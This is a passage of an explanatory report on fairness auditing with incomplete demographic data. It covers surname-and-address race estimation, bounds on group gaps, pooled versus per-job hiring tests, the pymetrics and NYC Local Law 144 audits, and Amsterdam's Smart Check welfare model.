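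0.4 × 17.5 / (0.4 × 17.5 + 0.6 × 1.5) = 0.89

This is higher than the estimate from the surname alone (40%) or the area alone (70%), because both are well above the national figure of 17%.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails, for example, when a surname is concentrated in one immigrant community. The method can also give wrong estimates for people who take a spouse's surname. Many surnames are common among both black and white Americans, so the method relies heavily on residential segregation to distinguish these two groups. Surnames and addresses are very weak evidence of disability.

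*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) compared such estimates, some of which also used first names, with voters' self-reported race in six southern states. The estimates identified black voters with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, which is good, but they still put many people in the wrong group.

### How errors change the measured gap

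Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with true selection rates of 60% and 40%. An evaluator mislabels a random 20% of each group as members of the other. The people labelled A are then 80% members of A and 20% members of B, so their selection rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The rate for those labelled B is 44%. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79, just below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. If the evaluator misassigned 25% of each group, the ratio would be 0.82, and the classifier would pass because of the additional assignment errors.

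Random errors shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. If B makes up only 10% of the people, the same 20% error rate means that most people labelled B belong to A, and the measured gap falls to under 6 points.

If the errors are random and the evaluator knows their rate, the correction is easy. In the example with equal groups, dividing the measured gap by the difference between the two rates gives the true gap, 12 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 20. But errors in BISG are rarely random, because addresses are related to income and income is related to many decisions. The method tends to mislabel members of B who live in mostly-A neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are richer, these people are more likely than the rest of B to get a loan. Counting them as members of A removes successful applicants from B's record and adds them to A's.

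Suppose again that the evaluator mislabels 200 people in each group. This time the lender approved 120 of the 200 from B and 80 of the 200 from A. The group labelled A now contains 600 − 80 + 120 = 640 approved applicants, and the group labelled B contains 360. The measured gap is 28 points, although the true gap is still 20.

Some evaluators avoid assigning people to a single group and weight them by probability instead. Someone with an 80% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 in B. This sounds more careful, but it can make the estimate worse. A further option is to fit a straight line that predicts the decision from the estimated probability, and to take its slope as the gap. The two examples give these results, in percentage points:

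| Errors | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting by probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| Related to the decision | 20 | 28 | 17 | 47 |

Elzayn and colleagues prove how far the last two methods are from the truth in large samples:

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(d, m | p)] / Var(m)

slope = true gap + E[Cov(d, p | m)] / Var(p)

Here d is the decision, m is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and p is the estimated probability of belonging to A. E means the average, Var the variance and Cov the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The covariance in the upper formula is positive if, among people with the same p, members of A do better than members of B. The covariance in the lower formula is positive if, within each actual group, people with a higher p do better.

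When both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the weighted gap and the slope. The slope is the larger of the two if the covariances are positive, and the weighted gap is larger if they are negative. An evaluator who has only estimates of group membership can't calculate either covariance, because both involve real membership.

### A small sample with known membership

The covariances can come from a small sample of people whose group is known. Elzayn and colleagues trained models to predict who voted in 2016 and tested them on 150,000 people in each of the six states. They treated race as known for only 1,500 people per state and estimated it for the rest. They calculated ranges for the gaps between black voters and everyone else in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates.

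Every range contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and almost every one showed which group had the higher rate. An older method that doesn't use a sample with known group membership also gave ranges that always contained the true gap, but only because they typically ran from −50 to +50 points. On average, its ranges were 3.8 times as wide as the newer method's.

A random sample is useful even without estimates for everyone else. With 1,500 people split equally between the groups and the rates used above, the measured gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin grows to about 8 points if B is a tenth of the sample. It is larger still for true positive rates, because only qualified people count. Adding the estimates for the other 148,500 people helps most when the sample contains few members of the smaller group.

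The sample has to be random, or close to it. The researchers could choose theirs at random because they already had data on everyone's race. A company usually has to rely on whoever replies to a survey, and respondents may have different covariances from everyone else. Still, surveying a small sample is easier to defend as "strictly necessary" under EU law than asking every applicant, and a US lender can conduct such a survey as a self-test.

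The same researchers used the method to train models on data from Florida. They set limits on the three gaps and required the covariances in the known sample to have the right sign, so that the slope would be a valid upper bound. The models stayed within the limit in all 12 combinations of gap and limit. Models trained on the 1,500 known cases alone never did, and two rival methods met the limit only once in total. Voting is a convenient test because some states record voters' race. But no organisation decides who votes, so a lender would still have to check that the method works on its own decisions.

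### Linking separate datasets

Sometimes another organisation has the missing information. An evaluator can match people by name and address to a public record that includes race, such as the voter files in those six states. This gives known group membership for the people who match, but it excludes anyone who isn't registered to vote.

Evaluators can also combine two datasets without matching individuals between them. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations, while a public census shows how occupation varies with ethnicity. Occupation links the two datasets, but neither shows how savings vary with ethnicity.

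Suppose the bank approves everyone with enough savings. It approved 800 of the 1,000 professionals in its records and 300 of the 1,000 manual workers. According to the census, 700 of the professionals and 300 of the manual workers belong to group A, and the rest belong to group B.

If savings don't depend on ethnicity within an occupation, the bank approved 80% of professionals and 30% of manual workers in each group. That makes 650 people approved in A and 450 in B, a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates.

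Without that assumption, many other answers fit the same data. The 200 professionals the bank rejected could all belong to A or all to B, and so could the 300 manual workers it approved. The bank could therefore have approved anywhere from 500 to 1,000 people in A, with the rest of its 1,100 approvals going to B. The gap could be anything from 10 points in B's favour to 90 points in A's.

The width of the range depends on which variables link the datasets. If the bank had approved every professional and no manual workers, occupation alone would determine the decision, and the gap would be exactly 40 points.

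Ramineni and colleagues tested this approach on simulated populations in which each variable had only two values. They created 1,000 populations, each with its own classifier, and made 25 pairs of incomplete datasets from each. In 24 of the 25 pairs, the two datasets described somewhat different populations, as a bank's customer records and a national census would. For each pair, they recorded the gap in up to 10,000 possible populations that fitted the data.

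The range contained the true gap in all 25,000 cases, as any complete range must when both datasets describe the same population, so its width is more informative. The width averaged 57 percentage points for the difference in selection rates and 1.83 for the impact ratio. A range of 1.83 in the impact ratio is usually far too wide to determine whether a classifier passes the four-fifths rule.

The researchers also recommend using the average of all the possible gaps as a single estimate, because its average error was only 0.2 points across thousands of invented populations. That average is small because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, so an organisation evaluating one population could easily be wrong by that much.

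A range of possible values can still be enough to judge a classifier. In a test on the Adult census data, every possible impact ratio was below 0.8, so the classifier failed the four-fifths rule regardless of the missing information. Assuming that the shared variable explains everything gave an almost exactly correct impact ratio in the COMPAS data, but the estimate was off by 0.05 in Adult. These errors could not have been known without the complete data. The method also becomes much slower with each added variable, and a real lender's model may use dozens.

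### Training without group labels

Several techniques are designed to produce a fair model without reliable group labels. Building such a model is a separate problem from verifying that it is fair, and the published experiments mostly address the first. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) reports the first head-to-head comparison of classifiers that use group labels, tolerate errors in them or ignore them.

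| Type of classifier | Number tested | Treatment of group labels | Consistently good performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2 | An ordinary feature | None |
| Standard fair | 7 | Assumes they are correct | Reweighting, and the method of Agarwal and colleagues |
| Noise-tolerant | 3 | Allows for errors | One based on privacy techniques |
| Attribute-blind | 2 | Doesn't use them | Adversarially reweighted learning |

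Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second model to find the kinds of people for whom the first makes the most mistakes, then gives those people more weight in training the first. The method doesn't use group labels, so it helps a disadvantaged group only if that group's members are among the people for whom the first model does badly.

The researchers used four datasets, on public health insurance, employment, law school admissions and hospital readmissions. They compared men with women, randomly flipped 10% to 90% of the sex labels, and repeated everything ten times. The three noise-tolerant classifiers were no better overall than the standard ones, and two of them had poor accuracy on every dataset at every noise level.

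Ghosh and colleagues report that adversarially reweighted learning, which is attribute-blind, was about as fair as methods with group labels on three of the four datasets. However, on two of the datasets even the unconstrained classifiers had roughly equal odds, so there was little unfairness to remove. The method by Agarwal and colleagues also stayed fair at every noise level, including 50%, where the group labels are random and a constraint based on them can't do much for the real groups. Dropping sex as a feature was probably enough in these datasets, and the methods might have ranked differently on a harder problem.

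The fairness measure can also understate unfairness. It averages the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate between groups, keeping their signs, so opposite differences cancel. If women's true positive rate is 10 points lower than men's and their false positive rate is 10 points higher, the measure is zero, even though the classifier is worse for women in both respects.

Ghosh and colleagues gave the classifiers the wrong group labels but always measured fairness with the right ones. A company with no group data could train the same attribute-blind model, but it couldn't check whether the model was fair. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that fairness can deteriorate after deployment, so a company needs group data for monitoring too.

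Training on estimated labels has the same limitation. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji found in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) that models trained this way can still be fairer than unconstrained ones, but lose more accuracy than models trained on true labels. They address this by applying the fairness constraint only to people whose group can be predicted with confidence. In most of their benchmarks, this gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than using everyone's true group. The evaluation still requires true labels, and they assume a small sample with both outcomes and known group membership is available for it.

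### What an audit should disclose

A fairness audit often compares several methods and recommends one. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested how much the recommendation depends on missing labels. Tomar used US census records for four prediction tasks, with 28 ways of splitting the data for each task and five random seeds. The five candidate methods were denied between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels, but Tomar used all the labels to measure fairness and choose which method to recommend.

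Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present and a different seed changed it more often, 53.8% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a new seed also changed which people were in the data, while hiding labels did not. Tomar acknowledges that the second figure would otherwise be lower. Even so, that figure is a good reason to distrust any audit that ran only once.

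When the methods had no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, but this figure includes switches between identical models. Without labels, two of the five methods produce the same model as ordinary training, and the audit broke ties alphabetically. Counting identical models as one lowered the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar also found that group-specific thresholds narrowed the equalised-odds gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-served combination. The gap narrowed largely because the model got worse for everybody, yet an audit that published only the gap would have reported a success.

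Tomar's proposed standard has nine items, which answer three questions:

| Question | What the audit should disclose |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | All candidate methods; the rule for choosing between them, including tie-breaks; any candidates that make identical predictions |
| How much would the result vary anyway? | How often a rerun with complete labels changes the result; how many people's group is unknown; whether some groups are missing more labels than others |
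| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combinations such as race and sex; accuracy for the worst-served group; which group that is, and how often it changes between reruns |

Some of this is already law in New York City, where published audits of hiring software must state the number of people whose group is unknown. Tomar argues that following the whole list takes little effort because it requires no new demographic data. That is true of most items, but an organisation with incomplete labels can't rerun its audit with complete ones. It can only rerun the audit on the people whose group it knows, and they may differ from the rest.

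The standard also has no item for how the organisation established group membership. Auditors who infer membership from surnames and addresses should say so, and should report the error rates of that inference on a sample with known membership and the range of gaps that those errors allow.

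## Small groups and pooled results in hiring

Even when an employer knows every applicant's group, a single job may attract only a few dozen applicants from a minority group, which may be too few to compare. Testing that job separately gives an imprecise answer. The employer can get a precise answer by pooling the applicants for many jobs, but that answer may be wrong.

US employment law gives a reason to test jobs separately. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits intentional discrimination. It also prohibits unintentional discrimination that is unjustified or avoidable, as Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains. The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines, which Bommasani and colleagues read as applying to each job. An impact ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation and help a plaintiff in court.

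The second kind of liability now faces political opposition. A 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of it, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports on a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing it contradicts Title VII.

### Testing one job

Suppose an employer selects 15 of 30 applicants from group A (50%) and 12 of 30 from group B (40%). To find out whether chance could easily produce this gap, an evaluator can use a two-sample z-test:

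z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together. With p̂ at 0.45, the denominator is 0.128 and z is about 0.78. The usual cut-off is 1.96, because chance alone puts z above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap of 10 points or more about 44% of the time, so the employer can't tell whether it treats the groups differently.

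An employer can't conclude from a nonsignificant result that it treats groups A and B equally. If the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, a test with 30 applicants per group has only about a 12% chance of detecting the difference, which is the test's statistical power. Raising the power to 80% would take about 385 applicants per group. With 30 per group and 15 selected from A, the result is significant only if the employer selects seven or fewer from B, an impact ratio of 0.47 or less.

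In small samples, the four-fifths rule can flag a disparity when the groups' true selection rates are equal. If both groups have a true selection rate of 50% and 30 people apply from each, one group's impact ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance more than a third of the time.

In very large samples, the z-test detects differences too small to matter. With 10,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, z is 2.8 but the impact ratio is 0.96. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count a job as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

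### Testing many jobs

An employer that tests 100 jobs for disparities at the 5% level should expect about five significant results even if no real disparities exist. The chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is a common remedy. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each job, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The evaluator then ranks the jobs from smallest p-value to largest. With m jobs, the limit for the kth job is 0.05 × k/m. The evaluator finds the last job whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that job and every job before it.

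For example, suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.60. Four are below 0.05. The correction's limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it flags only the first two. On average, no more than 5% of the jobs it flags should be false alarms. But it misses more real disparities, especially in jobs with few applicants.

### How pooling can reverse a result

Pooling results across jobs increases the sample, but it mixes the employer's decisions with the applicants' choices about where to apply.

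| | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

B has the lower selection rate in both jobs, and both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. In the pooled data B has the higher selection rate, because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A's impact ratio in the pooled data is 0.89, so the pooled result passes. A larger sample doesn't correct the reversal. The z-statistic for the pooled data is 2.7, which looks like strong evidence that the employer favours B.

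Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. An employer might select 80% of each group's applicants for job 1 and 40% for job 2. If 80% of group A's applicants apply for job 1 and 80% of group B's apply for job 2, the pooled selection rates are 72% for A and 48% for B.

A better way to use more data is to compare the groups within each job and then combine the results. Ten jobs like the one with 30 applicants per group would each have a z of 0.78, but together they would give about 2.5. This method compares only people who applied for the same job, so it avoids the reversal. It can still miss disparities that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Any average of the two would understate the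 disparity against black applicants in finance jobs.

### A hiring model built to pass the four-fifths rule

The company pymetrics screens job applicants with online games and builds a fairness constraint into its models. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. For each job, typically 50 to 100 of the employer's best current staff play the games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks. A model learns to distinguish these employees from a sample of earlier players, then scores applicants by how closely they play like the employees. Applicants above the 50th percentile usually count as "recommended" and those above the 70th as "highly recommended", though employers can choose other cut-offs.

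Pymetrics tests each model on a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 earlier players who stated their sex and race. It searches for the combination of game features that best predicts who resembles the employees while keeping the impact ratio at 0.8 or more. If no model passes, it deploys none. The models don't use sex or race to score anyone. The company stated in a white paper that it treats every algorithm this way (pymetrics, 2023).

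In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 to audit this claim. Under the university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, the company could not edit the results, but it had 30 days to respond to negative findings before publication. Wilson and colleagues say the company paid in full before they delivered their findings. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that the company did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

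The auditors examined the source code and the completed records of seven models. They spent most of their time on the one set of records that came with its data. They tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the training data, for example to resemble data from an employer whose chosen staff all belonged to one group, but they failed. The software allowed a data scientist to upload an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

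The auditors also found that some groups skipped more games or left more gaps in their data than others. The company filled each gap with the median value, which might have distorted the fairness test. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics passed their audit. They mainly checked whether the company ran the test it said it ran, and the evidence that it did is good. By agreement, they did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how the company rechecked models on real applicants after deployment.

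That last omission matters because people in the reference group applied for all sorts of jobs, and the applicants for a particular job may be different. The auditors raised this problem themselves. A model that only just passes on the reference group would also fall below a ratio of 0.8 about half the time, even among new applicants from the same population.

### What happened with real applicants

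The company's own researchers later published results for real applicants. Across 52 models, the average impact ratio for black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.93, well above 0.8. But the standard deviation was 0.10, so even with that average, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8 if the ratios followed a bell curve.

Bommasani and colleagues then obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings. In the pooled data, no racial group's impact ratio was below 0.8. The ratio for black applicants was 0.90 using pooled selection rates and 0.84 using an average across positions.

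The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants whose race was recorded. The table shows how many positions had an adverse impact on each group.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
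| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction removed 54 of the 136 positions flagged for black applicants. On average, about four at most of the remaining 82 should be false alarms. The uncorrected figures are still useful because a regulator might investigate a single employer without considering how many other jobs the vendor's models cover.

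The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions tested for black applicants, not of all 1,746. Nobody knows what share of the other 974 had the same problem.

The flagged positions averaged about 490 black applicants each, roughly three times as many as the other positions tested. This may be partly because the test detects a disparity more easily when more people apply. Some of the positions with fewer applicants could have equally large disparities that the test missed.

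If the models had recommended black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Only 17 positions had an adverse impact on women as a whole, and only one on men. But 44% of black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on black women, a combination of race and gender that the 2020 audit did not cover.

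Testing positions separately doesn't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly, so Bommasani and colleagues also examined repeated rejections. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than expected if the decisions had been independent. The researchers compared this with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, in which repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance.

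Bommasani and colleagues attribute the difference to employers' reliance on one vendor. That is plausible, particularly since some employers used the same model and each applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days. But the experimenters designed the fictitious applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so any consistent method of assessment would reject weaker applicants more often. They acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the one on adverse impact.

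### Applicants without recorded race

About 60% of applications had no recorded race. Pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Both figures may be right, because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect this information, and many applicants may never have seen the survey.

The researchers used only self-reported race, since they had no names from which to estimate it. They expect their results to understate the problem, because they couldn't count affected applicants of unknown race and had to exclude positions with too few applicants of known race. This is a good argument about the number of people and positions affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, depending on what the excluded positions were like and who answered the survey. Applicants filled in the survey straight after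 the games, so their answers probably didn't depend on whether the model had recommended them.

### What remains unknown about the constraint

The study shows that a model can satisfy a fairness constraint before deployment and fail the same test in use. It doesn't show whether the constraint helped, because nobody has published results for the unconstrained models. Without the constraint, the share of tested positions with an adverse impact on black applicants might have been 40%, or it might still have been 10.6%.

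It might still be possible to recover the missing baseline, because the models always give the same score for the same game results. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 people, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models. If pymetrics still has its training data, it could rebuild the models without the fairness constraint and score the same applicants, without affecting any real decision.

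There is no usable comparison with human recruiters either. In the experiment with fictitious applications, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively black names in 7% of positions. It measured how employers respond to a name on otherwise similar applications, whereas the 10.6% comes from comparing real applicants whose game results may differ. Stanford HAI nevertheless states in its summary of the study that the tools "increase racial bias", a claim that requires a baseline the study doesn't have.

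The researchers also had no data on job performance, so they can't tell whether the rejected applicants would have been good employees, or whether a different model would have served the employers equally well with less adverse impact.

Finally, the data include the models' recommendations but not the employers' hiring decisions. Bommasani and colleagues think that employers very probably rejected the applicants the models didn't recommend, but they don't know which of the others were hired. Equal recommendation rates wouldn't guarantee equal hiring. If a manager interviewed only "highly recommended" applicants, and one group's members mostly scored just above the lower cut-off, that group would get few interviews even if the model had recommended its members as often as any other group's.

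### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

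The audit must report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. This goes further than the pymetrics audit did. But DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance, allows choices that could hide a disparity:

- An audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they used it for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.
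- An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 200,000 applicants, that could mean 3,900 people, far more than a reliable test needs.
- The agency sets no standard for statistical significance. If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data, and the agency sets no requirements for those either.

The guidance prohibits auditors from estimating race or sex, so an employer that doesn't collect this information has to rely on other employers' data or test data.

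In the two-job example, an audit could report pooled impact ratios of 0.89 for A and 1.00 for B, even though B is at a disadvantage in both jobs. Bommasani and colleagues note that the guidance doesn't distinguish between pooled ratios and ratios for each position, and that the city's own worked example seems to merge all the data. They recommend testing each position separately. For positions with few applicants, an auditor could add a combined test that compares people only within the same job.

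The law sets no automatic consequences for a low impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Compliance also appears to be weak. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and an employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law or may not be covered by it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found one. A sample of 32 is too small to estimate how many employers comply, but the difference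 suggests that the city's count was low because it missed violations.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that the agency was enforcing more aggressively across its work under a new commissioner. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits, but those audits could still pool different jobs under the current guidance.

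## From test data to live decisions in Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Pymetrics' models passed the four-fifths rule on the company's reference group, but some later failed it with real applicants. The city of Amsterdam had a similar experience with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city corrected a disparity before launch, tried the model on live applications in 2023, and found a disparity in the opposite direction.

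### Why a constraint can hold in a test and fail in use

A test shows that a model satisfies a fairness constraint for one sample of people, at one threshold and with one mix of applicants. Results can differ in a new sample because of sampling error. A new threshold changes both groups' error rates, possibly by different amounts. A new mix of applicants can break the constraint even when the model is as accurate as before, which makes this effect easier to overlook.

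Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%.

| Positives among applicants | Correct flags per 1,000 applicants | Wrong flags per 1,000 applicants | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 7% | 49 | 279 | 15% |

Both rows have the same error rates, but the second has far more negatives, so most of the model's flags there are mistakes.

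The share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags also depends on the mix:

share wrongly flagged = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If half the people in each of the two groups are positives in the test data, this model wrongly flags 15% of both groups. If the base rates in live use are 7% in one group and 20% in the other, it wrongly flags 27.9% of the first and 24% of the second. The model still satisfies equalised odds, but it no longer satisfies the constraint Amsterdam chose, which was to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged.

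### A model trained on past investigations

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the city's enforcement department. Investigators there can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to make the first selection of applications for investigation in place of the caseworker, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

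Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine. It calculates a separate score for each feature and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each feature contributed. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that the calculation behind each feature's score is still opaque. The final version used 15 features, including earlier benefits, income, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

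The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which differed greatly from the applications it would later screen. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Even 7% probably overstates how many had done something wrong, since a city adviser told the reporters that more than half of investigations into applications found nothing. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates put the fraudulent share at about 3%. If 3% of cases were positives, about 7% of the flags raised by the model in the table above would be correct.

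The label also depended on judgement, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. If staff had been too quick to suspect some group in the past, the model could learn the same bias.

### The first test

The city defined fairness as an equal "false positive share" across groups, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. The measure is also practical, because an evaluator only has to check the flagged applications and count the rest. Calculating a false positive rate would also require knowing how many of the unflagged people had done nothing wrong.

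The drawback is that people who did warrant investigation dilute the share. If one group contains more of them, its innocent members can face a higher risk than innocent people in the other group, even when the two shares are equal.

For its first test, the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

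| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

On the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The measure in the last row of the table favours non-Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often right. The city thought this measure was about the model's efficiency rather than its overall effect on vulnerable groups, and so rejected it.

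Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group that was not worth investigating. This implies that 60% of the non-Dutch people and 47% of the Dutch people in these figures were worth investigating, many times the proportion that caseworkers normally flagged.

The city also measured how often its own caseworkers wrongly flagged people from each group, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. It could do this because caseworkers were still screening applications as usual and the model's flags affected nobody. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, the opposite of the model's pattern. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

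### Reweighting by nationality

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that were worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that were not worth investigating, it did the reverse.

A common formula for such weights is:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases with both

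Suppose that 250 of 500 past Western cases and 300 of 500 past non-Western cases are positives, so 55% of all 1,000 cases are positives. The weight for a Western positive is 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.25 = 1.10. The other weights are 0.90 for a Western negative, 0.92 for a non-Western positive and 1.13 for a non-Western negative. In the weighted data, 55% of each group are positives, so a feature that merely stands in for nationality is less useful to the model. The city's weights were also above 1 for Western positives and non-Western negatives, and below 1 for the other two groups. The city needed applicants' nationalities to train the model this way, but not to score new applications.

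Reweighting doesn't set a limit on any error rate, so the city had to retrain the model and measure the result. The correction worked in the city's tests, where the retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal testing, its accuracy was also 20% above the caseworkers'. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

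Other disparities remained or grew. The city did not try to correct the disparity against men, and it persisted. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags widened substantially. Among people who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting increased the difference. The city didn't know this because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

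Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality wouldn't guarantee fairness to combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. The city had also decided to reweight because of the results of the first test, so it could no longer use the same applications to test the corrected model independently.

### The live pilot

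Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's pages give April as the start. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. According to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second employee investigated those that did, and a third made the final decision. Applications that the model didn't flag went to ordinary caseworkers, who could still refer them to enforcement. Problems that the model missed would normally be found only if those caseworkers noticed them.

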